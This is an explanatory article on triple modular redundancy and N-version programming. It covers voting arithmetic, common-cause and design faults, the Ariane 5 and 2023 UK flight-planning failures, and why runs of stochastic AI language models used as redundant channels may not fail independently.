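# N-version programming and triple modular redundancy, and why stochastic AI systems do not fail independently

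## Faults, channels, voters and independence

Triple modular redundancy and N-version programming are two ways to keep a computer system giving correct answers after part of it fails. Triple modular redundancy runs three copies of a component on the same input and uses whatever answer at least two of them give. N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Several teams each write a program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Triple modular redundancy was developed for hardware that wears out, and *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) describes its use in the Apollo guidance and control system. N-version programming protects against mistakes in the software itself. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection among its applications.

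Each redundant unit is a *channel*, and the component that compares the channels' outputs and chooses one is the *voter*. In N-version programming, the program inside a channel is a *version*. Voters seldom just count matching outputs, because two healthy channels computing the same quantity may differ in the last digits. One common design, described by Hitt and Mulcare, passes on the middle of three values and declares a channel faulty only when its value is too far from the middle one for too long. Tight limits produce false alarms, and loose ones delay the response to a real fault.

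The large gains predicted for both methods depend on the assumption that the channels fail independently. This assumption is often reasonable for hardware that wears out, but it is much more doubtful for software because of the kind of faults software has.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a *failure* as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error. If a programmer writes "less than" where the specification requires "less than or equal to", the program contains a fault, which can lie dormant for years. When an input falls exactly on the boundary, a variable takes the wrong value, which is an error. If that value reaches the output,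 the program fails. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the wrong value or doesn't use it. The specification can contain faults too, and a program that follows a faulty specification exactly still fails its users.

Hardware faults often come from physical decay. The international safety standard IEC 61508, quoted in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification*, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time because the hardware has degraded. A cracked joint in one unit does not damage the unit beside it. The standard contrasts random failures with systematic ones, which follow deterministically from a cause and which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors can eliminate. A *design fault*, meaning a mistake in a specification, program or model, is present in every copy of the component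 and causes systematic failures.

The first flight of the European Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, showed how little a spare copy helps in that case. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had two inertial reference systems to measure its attitude and motion, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds after main engine ignition began, the software in both units tried to convert a number larger than its designers expected, which raised an error. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. This rule was based on the belief that an error meant broken hardware, which a backup could handle. The standby unit stopped first and the active one almost at the same moment, although the report describes both as still healthy. The rocket then veered off its path and exploded.

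The rule that identical copies do nothing against design faults has an exception. Avizienis and colleagues observe that most faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive, meaning that they become active only under intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests that are hard to reproduce. Returning the program to an earlier state and running it again can avoid triggering such a fault a second time. Neither a rerun nor a second copy helps against a fault that the same input triggers every time, so the channels need separate designs, which engineers call *design diversity*.

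A *common cause* is a single fault or condition that makes several channels fail together. It can be a design fault in identical channels or a physical condition such as lightning, heat or vibration. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. By 2001 Hitt and Mulcare judged that common-cause failures had replaced physical hardware faults as the dominant threat to safety-critical avionics.

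### Masking a failure and detecting one

When channels disagree, a system can *mask* the failure by using the majority answer and continuing to run, or it can only *detect* the failure and switch to a safe state. Masking takes at least three channels, because two that disagree have no majority. Two are enough for detection, because if they should agree and do not, at least one is wrong, and a system that can stop safely does not need to find out which.

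Knight and Leveson describe two working systems of this kind. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected after a short delay if they differed by more than a set threshold. The crew could then fly and land safely using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways controlled its signals around Gothenburg with two programs, and the lights turned red whenever the programs gave different results. An aircraft whose primary controls depend on computers has no comparable safe state to switch to. Hitt and Mulcare note that such controls must typically keep working after two failures. Once failures have reduced the system to two channels, the voter can still detect the next failure but cannot identify the faulty channel.

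When a system has a safe state, detecting faults is easier than masking them. Bishop compares three programs that vote with two whose outputs are compared, on the pessimistic assumption that all faulty programs contain similar faults. If each program has a 90% chance of being fault-free, three programs contain a fault-free majority with probability 0.97, while two contain at least one fault-free program with probability 0.99. At a 50% chance, the figures are 0.50 and 0.75. However, the pair stops whenever either channel goes wrong. Masking lets the system continue, but a voter that outvotes a broken channel also conceals the loss of protection. Avizienis and colleagues therefore note that practical systems generally combine masking with detection.

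Neither arrangement copes with every *coincident failure*, in which two or more channels fail on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs match. If the wrong outputs match, a pair detects nothing, and a trio may pass on the wrong answer as the majority's. If they differ, the pair detects the disagreement, but the trio may have no majority. One critic of Knight and Leveson's work argued that a multi-version system produces a wrong result only when its versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that if giving no result counted as success, any program could become arbitrarily reliable by aborting on every run. Their answer is right for a system that has to keep running, but the critic's definition is closer to what matters for a railway signal.

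### What independence means

Engineers often grade a protective system by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails on an input drawn from its expected use. A given program either fails on a given input every time or never does, so the chance comes from which inputs arrive. Lundteigen and Rausand note that systematic faults in general are deterministic, but that if a fault's trigger occurs at random, one can argue that the failures are random too. The probability therefore depends on both the program and how it is used. The units that failed on Ariane 5 ran practically the same software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

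Two channels A and B have *failure independence* when

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

where both probabilities refer to the same random input. Put another way, B fails no more often on the inputs that defeat A than it does on inputs in general.

Suppose each channel fails on 1,000 inputs out of a million, a probability of 0.001. If the channels failed independently, both would fail on about one input in the million, because 0.001 × 0.001 is 0.000001. If testing instead finds 100 shared failures, the probability that both fail is 0.0001, which is a tenth of the single-channel probability but 100 times the prediction. Bishop calls the ratio of actual to predicted coincident failures the dependency factor, and here it is 100. The factor is 1 when failures are independent and below 1 when the channels tend to fail on different inputs. Its maximum in this example is 1,000, when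 both channels fail on exactly the same inputs and the second adds nothing.

An error of that size matters to anyone who approves safety systems. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, and *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) gives the target for each. For rarely used functions, the strictest level covers probabilities of dangerous failure on demand from 0.00001 up to 0.0001, and the second-strictest covers 0.0001 up to 0.001. If every failure in the example is dangerous, an engineer who assumed independence would calculate a probability too low even for the strictest level's range, while the pair's actual probability falls in the range for the second-strictest level.

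The word "independent" causes part of the confusion around this assumption because it describes both how people work and how failures occur. Knight and Leveson told their programmers not to discuss the project among themselves, which made the development independent but did not determine how the programs would fail. People who never speak to each other still face the same problem, and they may make mistakes at the same difficult points, such as boundary conditions. Theorists later expressed this with a difficulty function, which gives the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on each input. In *Design Diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) distinguish between differences in the development process, in the resulting programs, and in the programs' failures. Each influences the next without guaranteeing it, and the three researchers state explicitly that even "strictly independent"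 development does not justify assuming independent failures.

Programs that look different are not guaranteed to fail independently either. Many of the faults behind the coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment seemed unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the programs. This puzzled the two researchers until they looked at what each program was computing for the inputs in question. They concluded that "independence is a statistical property and must be tested statistically", which in practice means running the programs on many inputs and counting failures. If the test shows that two channels do not fail independently, multiplying their failure probabilities no longer gives the probability that both fail. Redundancy can still be useful, because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, when either channel is enough to trigger the protective action, the system's probability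 of failure on demand cannot be higher than that of either channel alone.

### Channels that are AI models

The programs described so far give the same answer whenever they receive the same input. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, usually does not. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called *sampling*. One different draw can change the rest of the text, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, which should remove chance, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company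 Thinking Machines Lab, reports that online model services still vary at that setting. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that changes in server load alter the number of requests the machine processes as one batch, which is enough to alter the output. Operators can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that makes even sampled output repeatable by fixing the seed of the random draws, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

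A stochastic AI system can go wrong in two ways that loosely resemble random hardware faults and design faults. An unlucky random draw spoils one run without affecting the next, much as a random hardware fault strikes one unit. Something the model has learned wrongly, or never learned, is present in every copy, like a design fault. The resemblance is loose because a gap in what the model has learned may only make a wrong answer more likely, not certain. Two runs can therefore use separate random draws and still fail together more often than the multiplication rule predicts, because the same questions are hard for both.

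Using different models is the natural remedy. A *training family* is a group of models that come from one developer's line of base models, data and training methods, such as Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models. The borders between families are not always clear. Google, for instance, develops both Gemini and Gemma. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents instead of human programmers. To keep the versions separate, the original experiment relied on using two universities and on students not talking to each other, while the 2026 experiment relied on different vendors, model lineages and programming languages. The paper also lists what might still link the versions, including overlapping lineages and shared training text. The corresponding worry in the original experiment was a shared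 university curriculum.

For human teams, the question is whether channels built by separate teams fail independently. For AI models, a further question is whether changing only the training family gives as much independence when the specification, and perhaps much of the training text, stays the same.

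## Triple modular redundancy and the faults it can mask

Triple modular redundancy grew out of theoretical work by the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) on how a machine could give dependable results when each of its components had some chance of malfunctioning at every step. He presented this work, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, in lectures in 1952 and published it in 1956. His basic idea was a majority vote among identical machines, taken by a component with three inputs and one output that he called the majority organ.

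His analysis assumed that the majority organs were unreliable too. If each organ malfunctions with probability ε, and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). When ε is small, repeated voting keeps the error rate close to ε. At ε = 0.08, it settles at about 0.1. Once ε reaches 1/6, the error rate rises from stage to stage toward 1/2, where the output is no better than chance.

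Von Neumann's first full construction roughly tripled the number of components with each extra step in the calculation, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components. His second method sent each signal along a bundle of parallel lines. With components that malfunctioned once in 200 operations, a machine designed around 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. He considered both methods impractical with the technology of the time.

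Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, applied the vote to larger units and worked out what it would require in a real computer. They were concerned with space and military computers that nobody could repair during operation. A typical application might require a 95% chance of surviving about a hundred hours, roughly the mean time to failure of existing systems. Without redundancy, meeting that requirement would have taken components that each lasted about twenty times as long.

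The launch computer of the Saturn V, the rocket that sent Apollo astronauts to the Moon, combined triplicated logic with duplicated memory. NASA design guidance describes both techniques. Two copies of the memory were enough because the computer could switch to the second when the first produced an error, and keep using the second until it produced an error too. Memory failures would stop the computer only if they occurred in both copies at the same storage location and at the same time.

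### The arithmetic of a two-out-of-three vote

Reliability here means the probability that a system does not fail under specified conditions, usually over a stated period. Let R be the reliability of one channel, and suppose for now that the channels fail independently and the voter never fails. The trio works if all three channels work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do. Any of the three may be the one that fails, so exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R). Adding the two probabilities gives

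R(trio) = R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

If the system has a single voter with reliability Rv, and a failed voter means a failed system, then

R(system) = Rv(3R² − 2R³)

| One channel | Trio, perfect voter | Trio, voter reliability 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.9987 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.971 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4995 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.3516 |

With channels of reliability 0.99, a perfect voter cuts the chance of failure from 1% to 0.03%. At 0.9 the improvement is proportionally much smaller, from 10% to 2.8%. At 0.4 voting raises the chance of failure from 60% to 64.8%, because two or more channels will usually fail. If R is the reliability of each channel, three channels with a voter are more reliable than one by 3R² − 2R³ − R, which factors into R(1 − R)(2R − 1). Voting therefore improves reliability when R is above 0.5 and reduces it when R is below 0.5. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded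 that redundancy greatly improves a system that is already reliable, but does little for an unreliable one and can make it worse.

Because reliability falls with time, the same trio can be better than a single channel on a short mission and worse on a long one. Suppose each channel has a constant failure rate λ, meaning that a working channel is equally likely to fail in the next hour however old it is. Its reliability after time t is e^(−λt), its mean life is 1/λ, and the trio's reliability is 3e^(−2λt) − 2e^(−3λt). On average, the first failure occurs after 1/(3λ) and the second occurs 1/(2λ) later. The trio stops at the second failure, so its mean life is 5/(6λ). This is shorter than the mean life of one channel because the trio stops while its last channel still works.

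If one channel has a mean life of 1,000 hours, the trio's is about 833 hours. On a 10-hour mission, however, a single channel has about a 1% chance of failing and the trio 0.03%. The two are equally reliable at 693 hours, when R has fallen to 0.5. At 1,000 hours, a single channel has a 37% chance of still working and the trio 31%. Mean life is therefore a poor guide to choosing between them, at least for short missions.

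All these figures assume that failures are permanent and go unrepaired. Lyons and Vanderkulk pointed out that a modified voter could indicate which unit had failed, so that technicians could replace it while the computer kept running. They also expected the vote to mask most intermittent failures. This is a considerable advantage, because several studies cited by Hitt and Mulcare found that most detected hardware errors come from transient faults and only a small fraction from permanent ones.

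### Protecting the voter

A single voter limits the reliability of the whole system. With three channels of reliability 0.99, a voter that fails once in a thousand missions raises the system's failure probability from 0.03% to 0.13%, so most of the remaining risk comes from the voter. A voter that is only as reliable as a channel makes the system less reliable than one channel alone. Von Neumann had stated the general limit that no machine can be more reliable than the last component its output passes through.

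Lyons and Vanderkulk used three voters in place of one. They divided the computer into modules, made three copies of each, and placed a voter in front of every copy. Each voter receives the outputs of all three copies of the preceding module and passes the majority value to the copy it feeds. If one voter fails, only that copy receives a wrong value, and the next row of voters outvotes it. A voter failure therefore does no more harm than a failure of the copy it feeds. In the example above, the failure probability drops from 0.13% to about 0.036% if another row of voters follows.

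Dividing the computer into modules also solves much of the problem with long missions. Two failures now defeat the system only if they affect different copies of the same module. If the whole computer has reliability R₀ and consists of m equally reliable modules, each module has reliability R₀^(1/m). With perfect voters, the reliability of the complete system is

(3R₀^(2/m) − 2R₀^(3/m))^m

For a mission as long as the computer's mean life, its reliability without redundancy, R₀, is about 0.37. Tripling the whole computer lowers reliability to 0.31, whereas dividing the computer into 60 modules and tripling each one raises it to 0.95.

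More modules would always improve reliability if voters were perfect, but real voters also fail. Lyons and Vanderkulk showed that the system's reliability eventually falls towards zero as the number of modules grows. With a voter reliability of 0.999, they found that system reliability peaks at 0.988 with 1,000 modules. Each module is then about as likely to fail as the voting circuitry that feeds it, and the machine needs six times the equipment of the original. With 67 modules, reliability is 0.95 and the machine needs only 3.2 times the equipment, which looks like a much better trade-off.

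Hitt and Mulcare describe flight control systems that vote on the incoming data, on the computed commands, and again at the input to the actuator, the device that moves a control surface. Placing the final vote at the actuator's input leaves fewer unprotected components after it.

### Separate faults and identical outputs

Besides a working voter, the formula assumes that faults strike the copies independently and that correct copies give identical outputs. Von Neumann stated both assumptions as conditions for his calculation.

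Engineers can do a good deal to keep physical faults separate. Hitt and Mulcare describe dividing a system into fault containment regions, groups of components that keep operating correctly despite any electrical or logical fault outside them. Each region needs its own power and clock, and electrical isolation from the others. Military aircraft may also need their regions placed in different equipment bays so that one weapon hit does not destroy them all.

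Some parts are hard to separate without creating new problems. One example, from Lyons and Vanderkulk, is the generator that supplies timing pulses to many modules. If all three copies of the computer share one generator, its failure can stop them all. Giving each copy its own generator removes that danger, but if there are no voters on the pulses, one failed generator disables a copy of every module, and the remaining two copies must then work without any failure. They calculated that, for equally reliable generators, three are better on short missions, but one is better once the mission exceeds about a fifth of the mean life of the equipment being driven.

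A common cause of failure affects the system's reliability in the same way as the failure of a single voter. If three channels are each 99% reliable and fail independently, the system fails with a probability of about 0.03%. Adding an event that has a probability of 0.1% and disables all three channels raises this to about 0.13%. Better channels cannot bring the figure below 0.1%, because the shared event alone has that probability.

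Copies in a vote can also fail together because they receive the same inputs. Von Neumann called his own assumption of a constant error probability unrealistic, because a component may be more likely to malfunction on some inputs than on others. An input that raises one copy's chance of malfunctioning is likely to raise the others' too.

To produce identical outputs, the copies also have to start from the same stored state and process the same inputs in the same order. NASA's F-8 research aircraft, which Hitt and Mulcare mention as an early test of electronic flight controls, relied on outputs that matched bit for bit rather than within a threshold. A voter comparing three AI models that answer in ordinary language would first need a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers are the same.

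When the copies run identical software, however, meeting this condition means their faults are no longer separate, because an input that triggers a deterministic design fault in one copy triggers it in all of them. The formula 3R² − 2R³ does not apply to such faults. If R is the probability that no such input arrives during the mission, the reliability of the three copies together is also R, and adding more copies would not raise it.

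When two channels fail together, a vote can remove the good one. Hitt and Mulcare note that this will happen in a system that replaces outvoted channels with spares. The Boeing 777's flight control computers therefore use three different types of processor, which protects them against some of the design faults that identical hardware would share.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The 1996 Ariane 5 explosion showed the same limit in a system with an active unit and a standby instead of three voting units. Both inertial reference systems failed to convert an internal value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software tried to convert it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767.

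The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the conversion to a routine that aligned the measuring platform and gave meaningful results only before lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, the routine kept running during the first part of the flight so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

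The developers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Horizontal bias stayed within its limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

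The standby unit had shut down about 0.05 seconds before the active one, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. A third identical unit would have run the same calculation on nearly the same velocity, so it would almost certainly have shut down too.

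The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board argued that engineers should assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods can show that it is correct. It also recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data. Following that recommendation would have helped here without any change to the redundancy, because the failed calculation served no purpose in flight.

### The UK flight-planning failure of 28 August 2023

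NATS (En Route) plc (NERL) is the main provider of air traffic services in the UK. On 28 August 2023, its automatic flight-planning system and the backup both stopped after receiving one valid flight plan. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, set up an independent panel to investigate. The panel's findings are in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

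The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and NERL's software had to find the part of the route that crossed UK airspace. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans to European countries, had added waypoints to the route. The software found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then searched for the exit. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there the code stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, much earlier in the route. The software treated the two as the same waypoint and therefore placed the exit from UK airspace before the entry.

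This impossible result raised a critical error, and the primary system disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The secondary system took over, processed the same plan and disconnected itself for the same reason. Both were offline about 20 seconds after the plan arrived. The secondary system had no real chance of covering this failure. The CAA report notes that the two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NERL and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the secondary system was there mainly to cover hardware failures and failed connections to other systems.

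Restarting the system did not help either. Only successful processing would remove the plan from the front of the queue, so the queue sent it again whenever engineers restored the connection. The supplier became involved only after more than four hours, and its engineers then found a way to isolate the plan. Automatic processing resumed almost six hours after the failure.

Unlike the rocket, the flight-planning system had a safe state. NERL could limit traffic and enter plans by hand, and the panel found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure. But manual entry handled only about 60 plans an hour, compared with around 800 in a busy period. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

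NERL defended the decision to stop, arguing that the software could not tell whether one flight plan was faulty or many. But the panel thought the design should have done more, such as setting the problem plan aside. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the secondary system should not have received data that had just stopped the primary. Their view seems more convincing, since withholding one plan would have been far cheaper than building and maintaining a second program.

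The panel also questioned why the backup did not use different software. NERL cited the cost of developing, integrating and assuring a second version, although it does use diverse software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft. The panel recommended only that NERL review its policy on where to use diverse software. The CAA (2026) has since confirmed action on all of the panel's recommendations, but the panel had not required a second program for flight planning.

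NERL's tests in June 2024 gave some idea of how a different program could have handled the flight plan. According to an addendum to the CAA report, the original 2018 version of the software also lacked the code to prevent the faulty search for an exit point, but it had a separate check that would have detected the invalid result. The software would then have sent the plan to staff for manual processing and carried on with the next one. The supplier left out that check when it rewrote the software in 2021 to support a change in the airspace. The 2018 version would have kept working on this flight plan when both copies of its successor stopped, although it was not a ready-made backup because it predated the airspace change.

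## N-version programming and the argument for it

In early 1975 Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, began looking for a way to make software tolerate its own faults, as hardware can tolerate a broken part by taking a majority vote among several channels. Copies of one program share its design faults, so he wanted separate teams to write different versions. Avizienis (1990) recalls in *Software Fault Tolerance* that he first called this redundant programming and renamed it N-version programming within two years, where N is the number of versions.

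He and his colleague Liming Chen published the first detailed account in 1977. They defined the method as the independent production of two or more functionally equivalent programs from one initial specification. "Independent" meant that the people writing one version did not discuss the work with those writing another. Wherever practical, the teams would also use different algorithms, programming languages and tools.

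The 1977 and 1978 papers discussed sets of 27 and 16 versions but gave little evidence of high reliability. According to Knight and Leveson, the 1978 study selected four of its 16 programs, added three that the researchers had written, and ran them on 32 inputs. On average, three versions voting together failed on 10% of the inputs. Avizienis later explained that the UCLA studies mainly aimed to develop the process, and that numerical predictions of reliability were a low priority.

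### A precedent from 1834

Before computing machines, people employed as "computers" calculated the numerical tables that astronomers and navigators used. In July 1834 the *Edinburgh Review* published *The calculating engine*, an article about the machine that Charles Babbage was building to replace them. *Automatic Computation*, a history of Babbage's work, attributes the article to Dionysius Lardner, with Babbage providing most of the technical material, though some catalogues list Babbage as the author. Lardner wrote that the surest check on a calculation was to have separate people do it, and that the check was even stronger if they used different methods.

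Avizienis quotes this passage as the first suggestion of multi-version computing. He leaves out the next sentence, in which Lardner warns that people working separately "frequently commit precisely the same error". Gaspard de Prony, who directed the production of a large set of French tables, several times received the same wrong number from three or more human computers. In another case, two people separately calculated the position of a star for the Astronomical Society's catalogue and made the same mistake. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error and recalculated the position, but first got the same wrong figure.

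Lardner was promoting Babbage's machine, so he had a motive to stress the failings of human calculation. Still, his cases are specific, and he carefully separated them from copied errors, such as six mistakes in a 1628 table of logarithms that reappeared in 13 sets of tables published in London over the next two centuries. He concluded that agreement between independent calculations was not a decisive test of their accuracy. Babbage was more confident in such agreement. In an 1837 manuscript, also quoted by Avizienis, he wrote that if his machine evaluated a formula in two or more distinct ways and the results agreed, "we may then be quite secure" of them.

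### How the teams work and the versions run

By 1990 the UCLA group had a detailed process. It starts from a specification that should state what the program must do without suggesting how, since hints about the method would push the teams toward the same design. The specification also defines the *cross-check points*, where the system compares the versions' results, and what the system does if there is no consensus.

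The programming teams are not allowed to communicate. A coordinating team distributes the specification and test data, answers questions in writing and runs the acceptance tests. It keeps every message so that investigators can later search for what Avizienis calls "fault leaks", such as a casual conversation, a mistake in a shared manual or a faulty compiler used by several teams. The specification can also require the teams to differ in training, location, algorithms, languages or testing methods.

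When the versions run, a supporting program gives them all the same inputs, waits for their results at each cross-check point and acts as the voter. The system therefore runs only as fast as the slowest version. The voter's decision rule can allow for small numerical differences or extra spaces in text. The supporting program can also use the consensus to repair a version that has gone wrong, but if most versions hold the same wrong values, the repair will be wrong too. The supporting program may itself contain design faults, and Avizienis considered writing it in several versions as well. He thought it might be more practical to verify a single version thoroughly and move most of it into hardware.

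### Recovery blocks

Brian Randell's group at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne was working on the same problem in a different way. In *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1978, a reprint of a 1975 paper), Randell wanted systems to cope with leftover design faults as well as hardware malfunctions. His *recovery block* contains two or more alternative programs and one acceptance test. The system runs the first program and tests its result. If the result fails, the system restores its state from before the program started and tries the next program. If none passes, it signals an error.

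A recovery block needs a way to judge a single result, whereas N-version programming only needs a way to compare several. Judging is easy for some tasks. A test for a sorting program, for example, can check that the records are in order and that none are missing. A steering command for an aircraft is harder to test without calculating it again. Avizienis points out that if the test does this by independent means, recovery blocks and N-version programming converge. The 2018 version of the UK flight-planning software had something close to an acceptance test, with manual processing by staff as the alternative.

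Recovery blocks normally run only one program at a time, which saves computing power, but after a failure they need time to go back and try again. Going back is also difficult when several programs exchange data, because returning one to an earlier state can force the others to return as well. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, call this the domino effect and describe how a single error can leave all the interacting programs unable to recover. N-version programming avoids this problem by comparing the versions' results before releasing them and correcting a faulty version without going back.

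### The predicted gain

The argument for N-version programming has four premises:

- The specification is right, so a version that follows it gives the right answer.
- Teams that work apart make different mistakes.
- Different mistakes cause failures on different inputs.
- The voter can recognise when versions agree.

If all four hold, most failures will affect one version at a time and the others will outvote it. Bishop distinguishes the idea that separate development makes coincident failures less likely from the "much stronger" assumption that the versions fail independently. An engineer needs the stronger assumption to calculate how much this helps by multiplying the failure probabilities.

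Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, so that p = 0.001, and the system fails whenever two or more versions do. With failure independence, the formula for a trio of hardware channels applies to software too. Written for failure instead of reliability, it gives

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.000003

That is about three failures in a million inputs, about 330 times fewer than with one version. With five versions, the probability that a majority fails is about 10p³, or one in 100 million.

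A small overlap between the versions' failures is enough to spoil this prediction, as with a common cause in hardware. Suppose that one in 100 of each version's failures comes from a fault that all the versions share. That fault alone causes ten failures per million inputs, and three versions fail about 13 times per million instead of three. Five versions would still fail at least ten times per million. The method's proponents knew of this danger by 1980. Avizienis and two colleagues had modeled it and found that reliability varied strongly with how often related faults let a wrong result through.

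### The cost argument

*Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that writing N versions costs around N times as much as writing one, although AI models have now made extra versions much cheaper. Supporters expected to recover the money elsewhere. Knight and Leveson quote Avizienis suggesting in 1984 that, by combining versions that had not gone through verification and validation, "we may be able to decrease cost while increasing reliability". In 1990 he still expected less spending on verification and a faster release. He also expected more competition among suppliers, because small companies in scattered places could each write a version.

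N-version programming looked attractive because its predicted gain in reliability would greatly reduce the testing needed. It takes about a million random tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a program fails on no more than three in a million inputs, but only about 3,000 to show that it fails on no more than one in 1,000. If failures were independent, some 9,000 tests spread over three versions could give roughly the same assurance as a million on one.

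Each test would also take less effort. Testers normally have to work out the right answer before they can judge a program's output, but with two versions they could run both on many inputs and investigate only the disagreements. Knight and Leveson report that this was a common argument for using two versions. One proposal even called for buying mail-order programs from hobbyists. Knight and Leveson also point out that two earlier experiments had accepted matching outputs as correct without an independent check, and so could have missed shared errors. The Astronomical Society had missed shared errors in its star catalogue in the same way.

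Poor versions would reduce the gain even if they failed independently, just as voting does little for unreliable hardware. By 1988 Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, was insisting that N-version programming "does not mean low quality versions". His position is more sensible than the earlier one, but it gives up much of the promised saving.

The extra cost also continues after release. When the requirements change, someone has to revise and recheck the specification, and then N separate teams have to modify their versions. Avizienis thought that a function with a very simple or very detailed specification left too little room for different designs, and that thorough checking or a proof of a single version might suit it better.

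### One specification for every team

A vote cannot correct a wrong specification, because every version that follows it will give the same wrong answer. Avizienis called the specification the "hard core" of the method and accepted that gaps and ambiguities in it could lead otherwise independent teams to related faults.

Early experiments supported his concern. Bishop describes one, known as KFK, in which three versions of a reactor shutdown program contained 104 faults, only 12 of which came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. Testing had removed most of the ordinary programming mistakes but only two of the specification faults, which several teams were likely to share.

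An ambiguity in the requirements does less harm than a plain error, since the teams may interpret it differently. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a simple reactor protection system. All the faults found by comparing the programs came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements, but five of them occurred in only one version and two occurred in a pair of versions.

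Using several specifications may not solve the problem. One UCLA study used three, in different notations, but Knight and Leveson objected that the same person had written them all. Bishop also noted that if two specifications are not quite equivalent, versions can disagree even when every programmer has followed their specification correctly.

Answers to the teams' questions can also link the versions. If the coordinator answers only the team that asked, the other teams may never learn about a gap in the specification. Sending the answer to everyone avoids this, but it also gives every team the same interpretation, so a wrong answer can cause a fault in every version. The UCLA process allows both kinds of reply. Knight and Leveson sent an answer to all their programmers when a question revealed a general flaw in the specification.

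Teams can ask many questions: an average of 150 each in one NASA experiment, compared with 11 in a later flight-control study. Sending corrections to every team is probably still the better choice. A UCLA study that did so found that only two of 93 faults were shared specification faults, and one of those arose because a change to the specification was not acted on.

### Correct versions that disagree

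Even with a perfect specification and no programming mistakes, the voter may find no agreement. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that versions cannot guarantee consistent results when they make decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision.

Suppose a specification requires a valve to open when the average of several pressure readings reaches 100. Two versions add the readings in different orders, and because computers round off long numbers, one gets 99.9999999 and the other 100.0000001. Both averages are accurate enough for any practical purpose, but the first version keeps the valve closed and the second opens it. A voter that tolerates small numerical differences cannot resolve this disagreement, because the outputs it compares are "open" and "closed", not numbers.

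Three versions with a yes-or-no output always produce a majority, although the voter may treat a correct version as faulty. When a program makes several yes-or-no decisions, there may be no majority. For example, one version may find the pressure just below its limit and choose procedure A. The other two find it just above the limit and check the temperature. One finds the temperature just below its limit and chooses procedure B, while the other finds it just above and chooses procedure C. All three outputs then differ even though no version has failed.

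Treating any pressure within 0.001 of the limit as having reached it only moves the boundary to 99.999, where the same thing can happen. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision, because rounding differences in an earlier experiment had made versions appear to fail. Such a function helps when many inputs fall exactly on a limit, but it does not remove the problem, and it makes every version depend on the same code.

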